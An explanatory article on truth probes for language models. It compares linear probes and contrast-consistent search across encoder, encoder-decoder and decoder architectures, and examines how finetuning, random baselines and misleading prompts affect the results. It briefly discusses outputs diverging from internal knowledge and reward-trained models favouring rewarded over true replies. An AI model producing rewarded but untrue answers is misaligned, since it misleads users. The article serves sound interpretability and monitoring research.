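# How the choice of model architecture and finetuning shapes truth-probing results

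## What is a truth probe, and what kinds of model is it used on?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to predict whether a statement is true or an answer correct. Researchers run statements through the model, record the activations, and fit the classifier to them without changing the model. They are interested in this technique because a model's output may not reflect the information inside it. A model that learned by imitating human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learned from human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid both problems by extracting answers from the activations instead of the output.

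Burns and colleagues used six models spanning three architectures and several kinds of training. A year later, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used only Llama 2, Meta's family of next-word predictors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used chat models from three developers. A result from one set of models may not hold for another. Comparing them requires some vocabulary.

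### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B that vector has 4,096 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

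activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

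Anyone who trains a probe therefore has to pick a token and a layer. Burns and colleagues used the last token at the last layer by default. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement, at a middle layer. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token, at a little under half the model's depth.

### How a linear probe works

Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its own weight and sums the results to get a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe predicts "true". The weights form a vector, and when the probe works, that vector is a truth direction.

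Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, x and y, and that six statements gave the values below.

| Statement | Activation (x, y) | Score 2x + y | Score 4x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (2, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| True B | (3, 2) | 8 | 10 |
| True C | (4, 6) | 14 | 10 |
| False A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False B | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| False C | (2, 5) | 9 | 3 |

The simplest way to choose the weights is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. The true statements average (3, 3) and the false ones (1, 2), so the direction is (2, 1) and the score is 2x + y. The threshold halfway between the two means is 6.5. With this threshold, the probe classifies True A as false and False C as true, so it gets four of six right. It makes these errors because the second coordinate varies widely for reasons unrelated to truth (it might track the topic).

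Logistic regression handles this better. It turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the examples' labels as probable as possible. When a straight line can separate the classes and nothing penalises large weights, it tends towards the line with the widest margin. Here that gives the direction (4, −1), where the negative weight on y cancels the nuisance variation. With a threshold of 5, this direction sorts all six examples correctly.

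A corrected version of the difference of means, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, does much the same in closed form. It multiplies the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together among statements with the same label. In the example, the result points along (23, −8) and also separates the classes. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, because nuisance variation may follow a different pattern in other datasets. They also point out that the direction logistic regression finds can differ from the one along which the model represents truth. In the table, the coordinates of each true statement equal those of the matching false statement plus (2, 1). The difference of means recovers that shift, although it classifies the statements less accurately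 than logistic regression.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but training sets often have only hundreds of statements. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Probes are therefore judged by their accuracy on statements they weren't trained on. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%, or on a different dataset. Suppose the toy example had two held-out statements, a true one at (3, 1) and a false one at (2, 6). Logistic regression would score them 11 and 2 and classify both correctly, while the difference of means would score them 7 and 10 and misclassify the false one.

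### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which, unlike both of those methods, doesn't need labels. It uses contrast pairs, in which each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". Exactly one of the two answers is correct, so CCS looks for a direction that classifies one as true and the other as false.

The two halves of a pair also differ in a trivial way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that read only the final word could give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0, which would be perfectly consistent and perfectly useless. CCS therefore normalises each class separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and the average "No" activation from all the "No" activations, so that the two groups no longer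 form separate clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they consider less important.)

The probe then maps each normalised activation to a probability p of being true. Writing x⁺ for the "Yes" version and x⁻ for the "No" version, training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

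The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the consistency loss is 0 but the confidence loss is 0.25, so the total is higher. The confidence loss would not be enough by itself, because a probe could reduce it to zero by giving every answer a probability of 0.

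To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of "Yes", ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and compares the result with 0.5. For the pair above, the average is 0.85. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is correct, because its losses are the same if "true" and "false" swap places. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this with compound statements, but in their evaluations they report the better of the two readings, so the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. The losses are also not specific to truth, and any other property that one half of each pair has and the other lacks could satisfy them equally well.

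### Accuracy, AUROC and what to compare them with

Accuracy is the share of items the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of true and false items, guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, so it needs no threshold. In the toy table, the difference of means ranks seven of the nine true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78, while its accuracy is 67%.

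A probe can have a perfect AUROC even when its accuracy is no better than chance. If a change of topic added 10 to every y in the table, all the logistic regression scores would drop by 10 and fall below the threshold. The probe would call every statement false, and its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUROC would be 1 because the true statements would still score higher than the false ones. Probes may therefore look better in studies that report AUROC than in studies that report accuracy with a fixed threshold, even if they are equally good. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe reliably ranks false statements above true ones.

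A raw score is hard to interpret without reference points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The probe's achievement is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 0.90, a probe score of 0.85 covers half the distance from floor to ceiling when the floor is 0.80, and 86% of it when the floor is 0.55. For truth probes the natural floor is a wording floor, the accuracy of a classifier given only the words. Garg computed text-only floors for four influential probing studies, one of them on truth, and found that some of the claims held up while the text itself largely explained others. Truth probing usually uses a narrower upper reference than Garg's, a supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of a probe trained with true labels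 on the same activations. Burns and colleagues use logistic regression as the ceiling when they assess CCS.

### The kinds of model, and what the last token is for

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the design with attention and MLP layers described above. They differ in which tokens can exchange information and in their training objectives. Both differences affect the last token's activation, which most truth probes use as input.

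**Encoders**, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, read in both directions, so every token can draw on every other. In pretraining, some of the tokens are hidden, usually about 15%, and the model learns to predict them. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) explains that only errors on these tokens count towards the loss. At a visible token, the most likely output is the token itself, which Burns and colleagues note is uninformative. Pretraining therefore doesn't directly train an encoder to represent at its last token whether a sentence is true. The last token may still carry information about the whole sentence, since this helps the model predict hidden tokens elsewhere, and CCS worked in a test on a DeBERTa model that had only masked pretraining.

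**Encoder-decoders**, such as T5, read the input with an encoder and write the output with a decoder. The decoder uses the encoder's activations as it writes, while its own activations at the last token are used to predict the next token of the output. Burns and colleagues probed the encoder by giving it the question and the proposed answer together and ignoring the decoder. They probed the decoder by putting the question into the encoder and the answer into the decoder. They kept whichever side generally gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. The "last token" activations therefore have different functions across these models, even though the architecture is the same.

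**Decoders**, such as GPT-J and the Llama models, read from left to right and predict the next token at every position. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) points out that, because of this reading order, the representation of earlier text is independent of what comes after it. In "Paris is in Italy", the activation at "Paris" would be identical if the sentence ended in "France". Only the final tokens can carry the truth of the whole statement, so they are a good place to probe. But the model uses their activations to predict what comes next, so truth is useful to a base model only as far as it helps with that prediction. Probability is easy to mistake for truth in such a model. Marks and Tegmark found that in simple statements about cities, the probability Llama 2 70B gave to the text correlated with truth at 0.85, but at −0.63 once they inserted "not".

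Decoders have become the standard design for general-purpose systems, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that "large language model" now mostly means a decoder. Comparing old probing results with new ones therefore usually means comparing different architectures, and the models tend to differ in size and training data too. A cleaner comparison would need models like those in Ettin, a suite from *Seq vs Seq* (2025) that pairs encoders and decoders with the same data, architecture and training recipe. In that suite, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder was trained further on masked text. The decoders had the advantage on generative tasks.

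Further training changes the last token's role again. In task finetuning, a pretrained model learns a specific task from labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this typically takes only a few thousand examples. UnifiedQA is a T5 model finetuned on question answering, and T0 is a T5 model finetuned on many tasks, including nine of the ten datasets in the CCS evaluation. Burns and colleagues also finetuned their two main encoders on MNLI, because encoders do not readily answer questions without it. Task finetuning directly trains the model to produce the correct label. UnifiedQA and T0 produce the label with the decoder. An encoder often produces it from a special token at the start of the text, in which case the last token affects the label only through the information that attention carries to that first position.

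Chat models are decoders that have been trained further in several stages. Supervised instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example replies, so at the last token of a prompt the model now has to predict how a helpful assistant would begin. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer. After this stage, the last token's activation supports replies that earn reward, whether or not they are true.

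A few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through four of them: the base model, supervised tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Its probes tracked information given earlier in the prompt, not truth. Their accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levelled off. The stages also differ in how much they change the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared base models with the models trained from them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Similarity stayed at 0.9998 or higher for checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but fell to between 0.79 and 0.96 for models finetuned on the written reasoning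 of a stronger model.

### Three senses in which a finding can carry over

The most literal sense is probe transfer, in which a probe trained on one model works unchanged on another. A developer could then keep a monitoring probe through a model update without collecting new labels.

A looser sense is that the same method, retrained on the second model, reaches a similar accuracy there. This is evidence that truth is linearly readable in both models, but they may still represent it differently. A probe trained on each model could reach 90% accuracy on that model, yet neither might work on the other.

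Failures can also recur across models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes reversed true and false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Earlier studies had reported the same problem with negation in older models. A shared failure is in some ways more informative than matching accuracy, since it suggests that the probes pick up the same wrong feature.

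Probe transfer, unlike the looser senses of transfer, requires the two models' coordinates to correspond. Each probe weight applies to a particular coordinate, which has no inherent meaning outside the model that produced it. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, but equal width would not help if the models had been trained independently. If a second model's activations were those of the toy table rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) became (−y, x), they would contain the same information, and a retrained probe with weights (1, 4) would sort the statements perfectly. The old weights (4, −1) would give every statement a score of 0 or less, classify every statement as false, and rank only two of the nine pairs correctly.

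A base model and its chat version avoid this problem because the chat version starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its coordinates. Further training may still rotate the relevant direction somewhat. In Tsatsos's experiments, which concerned harmful requests rather than truth, the direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees and the old probes worked about as well as before. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes that fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing the rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

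A probe has to be translated before it can be used on an unrelated model. Sadeghi and Becker ran neutral text through two models and fitted a linear map M that predicts model A's activations from model B's. If w is a probe for A, its score on A's activation is roughly w·(M h) = (Mᵀw)·h, up to a constant, where h is B's activation for the same text. Mᵀw is therefore a probe for B. Across Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, probes translated in this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. (An AUROC of 0.82, where the target's own probe has 0.90, would count as 0.32/0.40, or 80%.) *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had found something similar between two small Pythia models, and Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that difference-of-means probes lose the least performance in translation.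 These results suggest that the models organise their activations in related ways, but they do not count as probe transfer in the strict sense, because translation changes the probe's weights.

### Reading a label is different from showing that the model uses it

If a probe succeeds, the label can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not rely on that information. As Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the label.

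Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, such as deleting the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A change shows that the deleted component mattered, but no change is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far this moved the model towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements just as it labels true ones. With one training set, in Llama 2 13B, the direction found by difference of means scored 0.85 and the one found by logistic regression scored 0.33, although the two classified the statements about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found, in all three of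 the newer chat models they tested, that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was different from the one that best changed the model's behaviour, and that the second was closer to the difference of means.

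## How do encoders, encoder-decoders and decoders compare on the same test?

The widest side-by-side test of truth probes across architectures is from 2022, when Burns and colleagues ran CCS on two encoders, one decoder and three encoder-decoders. The models are long out of date, and none is a chat model. But most later studies used only decoders, so these results are still the main evidence on whether architecture matters.

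Burns and colleagues turned ten datasets into questions with two possible answers. Two of the datasets ask about the sentiment of a review, two about the topic of a text, two about whether one text supports or answers another, and two about which cause, effect or ending fits a short story. The other two are BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. From each dataset they sampled 1,000 examples (500 from the smallest), split evenly between the two answers, and kept 40% for testing. They wrote every example in about nine different wordings and averaged the results. In one contrast pair, both versions ask whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, but one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative".

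The table below gives average accuracy in percent. Zero-shot accuracy measures the model's own answers, which are based on the probabilities it gives to the two labels. "Calibrated" means that Burns and colleagues moved the threshold until half the answers fell on each side, which raised accuracy by about five points. The encoders were finetuned on MNLI, so their zero-shot answers come from comparing the probability that the text implies the answer with the probability that the text contradicts it.

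| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Training after pretraining | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | about 0.4 billion | MNLI | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | about 1.5 billion | MNLI | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | Decoder | 6 billion | None | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | None | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
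| UnifiedQA | Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Question answering | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Many tasks | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

Burns and colleagues state a size only for GPT-J. The other sizes are for the largest public versions, which they probably used. The example in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito et al., 2025), a software package for these probes, uses the largest DeBERTa v2 with MNLI finetuning.

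Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets, including some of the test examples. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four points more than calibrated zero-shot. Most of that advantage comes from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points ahead. The average gain for the other four models was just under two points, and for RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the model's own answers.

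### Architecture does not explain the ranking

Architecture alone does not determine how well a probe works. The two encoders' average CCS scores differ by 16 points, while those of RoBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-J, a decoder, differ by 0.4. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such an average at no more than about 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce the 0.4-point gap but not the 16-point one.

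Size does not explain the ranking either. DeBERTa beats GPT-J, a model four times as large, by 17 points on CCS, and it beats T5, which is about seven times as large, by 7 points. Finetuning explains more of the ranking. UnifiedQA has the same architecture as T5 and scores 10.6 points higher. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which introduced T0, reports that the finetuned model often outperforms models up to 16 times its size. But RoBERTa had the same MNLI finetuning as DeBERTa and only matched GPT-J, which had none.

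The models also differ in ways that the table doesn't show. Each developer chose its own pretraining text. Burns and colleagues put a separator token between question and answer for the encoders, a line break for GPT-J and a space for the encoder-decoders. The last token also has a different function in each architecture, as the previous section explained. Six models are too few to separate the effects of so many differences.

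Leaving out T0, the models differ more in how well CCS can find the answer without labels than in how well a supervised linear probe can read it. Their supervised ceilings lie within 12 points of each other, while their CCS scores span 20. Taking 50% as the floor, CCS covers about 80% of the distance to the ceiling in DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, 62% in T5, and only about 40% in RoBERTa and GPT-J.

### Random directions as a baseline

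That calculation assumes that a useless probe scores 50%. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) tested how untrained probes score by averaging the accuracy of ten random directions for each dataset and model. The test covered five of the ten datasets (the two sentiment sets, BoolQ, the news-topic set AG News and the inference set RTE) and three models: DeBERTa; GPT-Neo, a decoder; and UnifiedQA-Large, a smaller version of UnifiedQA, which was probed on both its encoder and decoder sides.

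They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which also uses no labels. It takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The last column shows the result of Garg's formula from the previous section, with the random direction as the floor and the supervised probe as the ceiling.

| Activations | Random direction | CCS | PCA | Supervised | CCS, share of the distance covered |
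|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 24% |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 | below zero |
| UnifiedQA-Large, encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 | 20% |
| UnifiedQA-Large, decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 71% |

In DeBERTa, CCS scores 27 points above guessing overall, but less than 5 points above random, untrained directions. It beats the random directions by 13 to 15 points on IMDB, Amazon and RTE, but does worse than them on BoolQ (66% against 71%) and AG News (50% against 65%).

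It may seem odd that a random direction can score 73%. Part of the reason is that the evaluation keeps the better of the two readings of each probe. With 400 test examples, this would lift pure coin-flipping to about 52%. The rest has to come from the activations. In effect, CCS answers "Yes" when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). For a linear probe with weights θ, that means

θ · (activation of "Yes" version − activation of "No" version) > 0

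Only the difference within each pair matters. Suppose this difference consists of a fixed vector m, which points one way when "Yes" is correct and the opposite way when "No" is, plus noise spread over many directions. A random direction will nearly always pick up a little of m and a little of the noise. Its expected accuracy, with the better reading kept, is then

½ + arctan(s)/π, where s² = (squared length of m) / (total variance of the noise)

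On IMDB film reviews, random directions scored 81% in DeBERTa and 55% in GPT-Neo, which correspond to s² values of about 2 and 0.03. Under these assumptions, the contrast between right and wrong answers in DeBERTa would be about twice as large as all the other variation combined. Real noise doesn't fit the assumptions exactly, so these figures are rough, but the difference between the models is very large.

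The random baseline therefore suggests that CCS's high score in DeBERTa owes more to the model than to the method. Right and wrong answers differ so much in DeBERTa's activations that many directions can separate them, so a high score is weak evidence that CCS has found a special one. In GPT-Neo the difference is so faint that CCS does no better than random directions, although a supervised probe still reaches 76%. The directions CCS finds are also less consistent in GPT-Neo. When Fry and colleagues trained 20 CCS probes on each dataset, the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.86 in DeBERTa and 0.53 in GPT-Neo.

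How could CCS do worse than no training at all? Fry and colleagues suggest that its loss favours directions with two properties: the two halves of each pair lie far apart, and the midpoints of the pairs lie close together. They wrote a simpler loss that makes this trade-off explicit,

loss = λ · (spread of midpoints) − (1 − λ) · (separation within pairs)

and looked for the value of λ that best reproduced the CCS directions. For DeBERTa it was above 0.97 on every dataset, so CCS behaves as if it cared mostly about the midpoints. On BoolQ and AG News, however, the most accurate value was 0, which ignores the midpoints altogether and is nearly the same as PCA. Accuracy then rose to 81% and 82.5%. The researchers needed labels to choose λ, so this is a diagnosis of CCS rather than a replacement for it.

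The ranking of the models also depends on the method. The decoder side of UnifiedQA-Large beats DeBERTa by 6 points with CCS, loses to it by 11 with PCA, and equals it with supervised probes. A comparison of architectures that uses only CCS therefore partly measures how well each model suits the CCS loss. This is clearest on AG News, where CCS scored between 50% and 59% in every architecture while the supervised probes scored 94% or more.

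Burns and colleagues reported no random baseline, so we can't tell how much of DeBERTa's 78.5% in their table is due to CCS. Random baselines are now more common. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a random probe alongside CCS and PCA on two much newer decoders, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Under ideal conditions, methods without labels performed well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the poor results for GPT-J and GPT-Neo do not reflect a general weakness of decoders. But no method was reliable on more realistic data. On a dataset of political claims, for example, most methods picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth.

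### Which side of an encoder-decoder to probe

An encoder-decoder can be probed in its encoder or its decoder, and the choice can matter more than the difference between architectures. In Fry and colleagues' test of UnifiedQA-Large, CCS scored 68.6% on the encoder and 83.1% on the decoder. Supervised probes on the two sides were only three points apart, so both sides contain most of the information.

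The gap comes mainly from BoolQ, on which CCS scored 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder. Without BoolQ, the average gap shrinks from 14 points to 7. UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, and the decoder had to produce the answers, so its near-perfect score may be due in large part to training on the same task. PCA reached 78% on BoolQ with the encoder, so the encoder does contain the answers to many of the questions. Averaged over all five datasets, PCA is almost equally accurate with the encoder and the decoder.

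Burns and colleagues probed UnifiedQA's encoder because it gave a lower CCS loss than the decoder. The BoolQ result suggests that selecting by loss could lead to the wrong choice, because the encoder's CCS probe gave more confident probabilities than the decoder's even though the encoder probe's accuracy was close to chance. In the larger UnifiedQA model that Burns and colleagues used, the choice made little difference under normal conditions, with accuracy of 82.1% for the encoder and 81.0% for the decoder.

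It made a large difference when they tried to mislead the model. They put questions with absurd answers before each example, including claims that telescopes work by beams from the eye and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the model to imitate these answers and get the next question wrong, even if its activations still contained the right answer.

| UnifiedQA, accuracy in percent | Normal prompt | Misleading prefix |
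|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0 | 73.5 |

The encoder probe held steady while the decoder probe fell almost as far as the model's own answers. This fits the decoder's role, since its last layer feeds directly into the output and anything that disrupts the output is likely to show up there too. The encoder would therefore be the better place to detect when a model's answers diverge from what its activations contain. In a decoder-only model, which has no encoder, the nearest equivalent is an earlier layer.

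This result comes from one model, though. The prefix changed the other five models' zero-shot accuracy by about three points or less, and GPT-J's rose. In DeBERTa, CCS accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.4%, while zero-shot accuracy fell by less than a point. It is also unclear whether UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell because the answers in the prefix were false or because the prefix was distracting. Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the answers were correct. With the prefix, many of the model's most likely next words on film reviews became numbers, like several of the absurd answers, instead of words for positive or negative. The test therefore shows that the encoder activations are robust to an odd context, but not that a probe stays accurate when false answers mislead the model.

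### Labels for a text and facts about the world

A probe that judges whether "positive" is the right label for a film review relies on the model understanding the text it is given, while a probe that judges whether Paris is in Italy relies on the model having learned a fact and retrieving it. Seven of the ten datasets in the Burns test are of the first type, because the sentiment, topic and inference questions, and BoolQ with its passages, supply the text that settles the answer. The story questions ask what is plausible. PIQA comes closest to testing world knowledge, but it asks about practical matters rather than facts such as a city's location.

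The sentiment datasets have a further weakness. Burns and colleagues trained their supervised probe on the activations of both halves of each pair together. For film reviews, the "negative" version always came first, so the probe could get the right answer by detecting whether the review was favourable, without detecting whether the label matched it. The supervised ceiling on these datasets could therefore be high even if the model had nothing like a representation of truth. CCS is less able to use this shortcut, because anything identical in the two halves cancels out when it compares them.

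Researchers have rarely tested encoders on plain factual statements. The clearest case is a baseline in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. A true example is "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and a false one puts the element indium in the lanthanide group. They trained a small non-linear classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the patterns of a single topic. They repeated this for every topic, using activations from two decoders, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and sentence embeddings from BERT, an encoder.

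| Topic held out | BERT | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 53.6 | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Inventions | 55.4 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Chemical elements | 56.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Animals | 52.3 | 60.6 | 77.7 |
| Companies | 55.3 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Scientific facts | 53.0 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | 54.3 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

BERT was barely better than guessing on any topic. The decoder figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of five layers, but even OPT's worst layer averaged 64.5%, ten points more than BERT. This order is the reverse of the one in the Burns test, where an encoder, DeBERTa, beat the only decoder by a wide margin.

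This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Even the larger standard version of BERT has only about 340 million parameters, a twentieth of OPT's 6.7 billion, and its developers trained it on far less text, so it may not have learned facts such as where Oranjestad is. The two decoders are also 12 points apart despite having the same number of layers and nearly the same size, so other differences between models can matter a lot. The BERT result is perhaps more useful as a rough baseline for how well a probe can do from wording alone. BERT's embeddings capture a good deal about the words in a sentence, so its low accuracy suggests that few cues in the wording carry over from one topic to another, and that the decoders' higher scores reflect more than phrasing.

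There is little other evidence on encoders, and it is weaker. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) plotted embeddings of political claims from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences, and found no pattern. But a plot in two or three dimensions can easily miss a direction that a probe would find in the full 384, and many political claims are not clearly true or false. There seems to be no published test of RoBERTa, DeBERTa or the more recent ModernBERT on plain facts. Newer work on Azaria and Mitchell's statements has tested only decoders, including all ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025).

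The matched encoders and decoders of the Ettin suite, from *Seq vs Seq*, would allow a much fairer test. Their benchmark results suggest that the type of question matters. The encoders did better on MNLI, where the text supplies the answer, but the decoders were far ahead on TriviaQA, where the model must recall facts. Yet on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder beat its matching decoder by 35.6% to 33.6%. Encoders can evidently do at least as well as decoders when choosing among given answers, which is closer to what a truth probe requires than recalling a name. BERT's poor result is therefore more likely due to its size and training data than to its reading in both directions.

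## Does finetuning on a labelled task create the signal that the probe finds?

The three models with the highest CCS scores in the six-model test (UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and T0) had all been finetuned on tasks. The probes may therefore have been detecting a signal that finetuning created. CCS would be much less useful if it worked only in models already trained to produce correct labels, because its purpose is to answer questions that people can't label.

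### What MNLI finetuning adds to an encoder

To let their encoders output answers directly, Burns and colleagues finetuned them on MNLI, a task of classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They used the same finetuned models for CCS to keep the comparison simple.

Finetuning on MNLI may have helped CCS, which searches for a feature that one half of each pair has and the other lacks. Suppose the question is whether "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The version that ends in "positive" resembles an entailed text, and the version that ends in "negative" resembles a contradicted one. A model trained on MNLI has learned to compute this difference. Masked pretraining does not train a model to make this distinction directly, but it does teach an encoder which words suit their context. Since "positive" fits a glowing review better than "negative", the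 encoder probably has some related signal, though it may be weak.

MNLI also resembles two of the ten test datasets, RTE and QNLI, which are inference tasks too. Still, RoBERTa's low score shows that finetuning on MNLI isn't enough to make CCS work.

Burns and colleagues checked whether finetuning was necessary by running CCS on a DeBERTa-v2 model that had only masked pretraining. They used 1,000 new Amazon reviews and a prompt that put the sentiment before the review, so that the last token belonged to the review rather than the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, against about 94% for the MNLI-finetuned model with the usual prompts. With 400 test reviews, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

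So finetuning did not create the signal on the Amazon dataset. But this is only one sentiment dataset, and an easy one. Burns and colleagues suspect that right and wrong answers differ especially clearly there. Masked pretraining also directly teaches models to fill in missing words like "positive" or "negative". A similar result on RTE or BoolQ, where the model has to work out what a passage implies, would be stronger evidence.

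They also tried to read the answer from the untuned model's outputs, which gave 71.6%. This understates the accuracy those outputs could have reached, because they used the model's predictions at the last token of the review, where the most likely output is the token already there. Hiding the sentiment word and having the model fill it in would have been fairer, but the test was meant to check whether CCS still works when the outputs are uninformative.

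### T5 before and after question-answering training

T5 and UnifiedQA are the closest matched pair in the test. According to *UnifiedQA* (2020), which introduced the model, its training started from the 11-billion-parameter T5, so the two have the same architecture and size. The table repeats their average accuracies and adds UnifiedQA's improvement, in percentage points and as a share of T5's error rate.

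| | T5 | UnifiedQA | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 58.8 | 80.4 | 21.6 | 52% |
| CCS | 71.5 | 82.1 | 10.6 | 37% |
| Supervised ceiling | 84.6 | 89.8 | 5.2 | 34% |

A supervised probe on T5 scored 84.6%, when it should have scored close to 50% if finetuning had created the signal from nothing. Most of what a linear probe needs was therefore already in T5's activations, and finetuning mainly taught the model to use it in its answers. The gap between CCS and the supervised ceiling narrowed from 13.1 points to 7.7 after finetuning, so the correct answer also seems to have become easier to find without labels.

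The second conclusion is less certain than the first. Accuracy gains are harder to make near 100%, so the reduction in errors is also a useful comparison. Errors fell by 37% for CCS and 34% for the supervised probe. By this measure, finetuning improved the activations about as much for CCS, which uses no labels, as for the supervised probe.

The high ceiling in T5 also doesn't prove that T5 represents correctness itself. A supervised probe is trained on about 600 labelled examples per dataset and can combine simpler features to predict the answer. On the film reviews, as the previous section explained, it only has to detect whether the review is favourable. T5 could represent a review's sentiment or an article's topic without representing whether the proposed answer is right.

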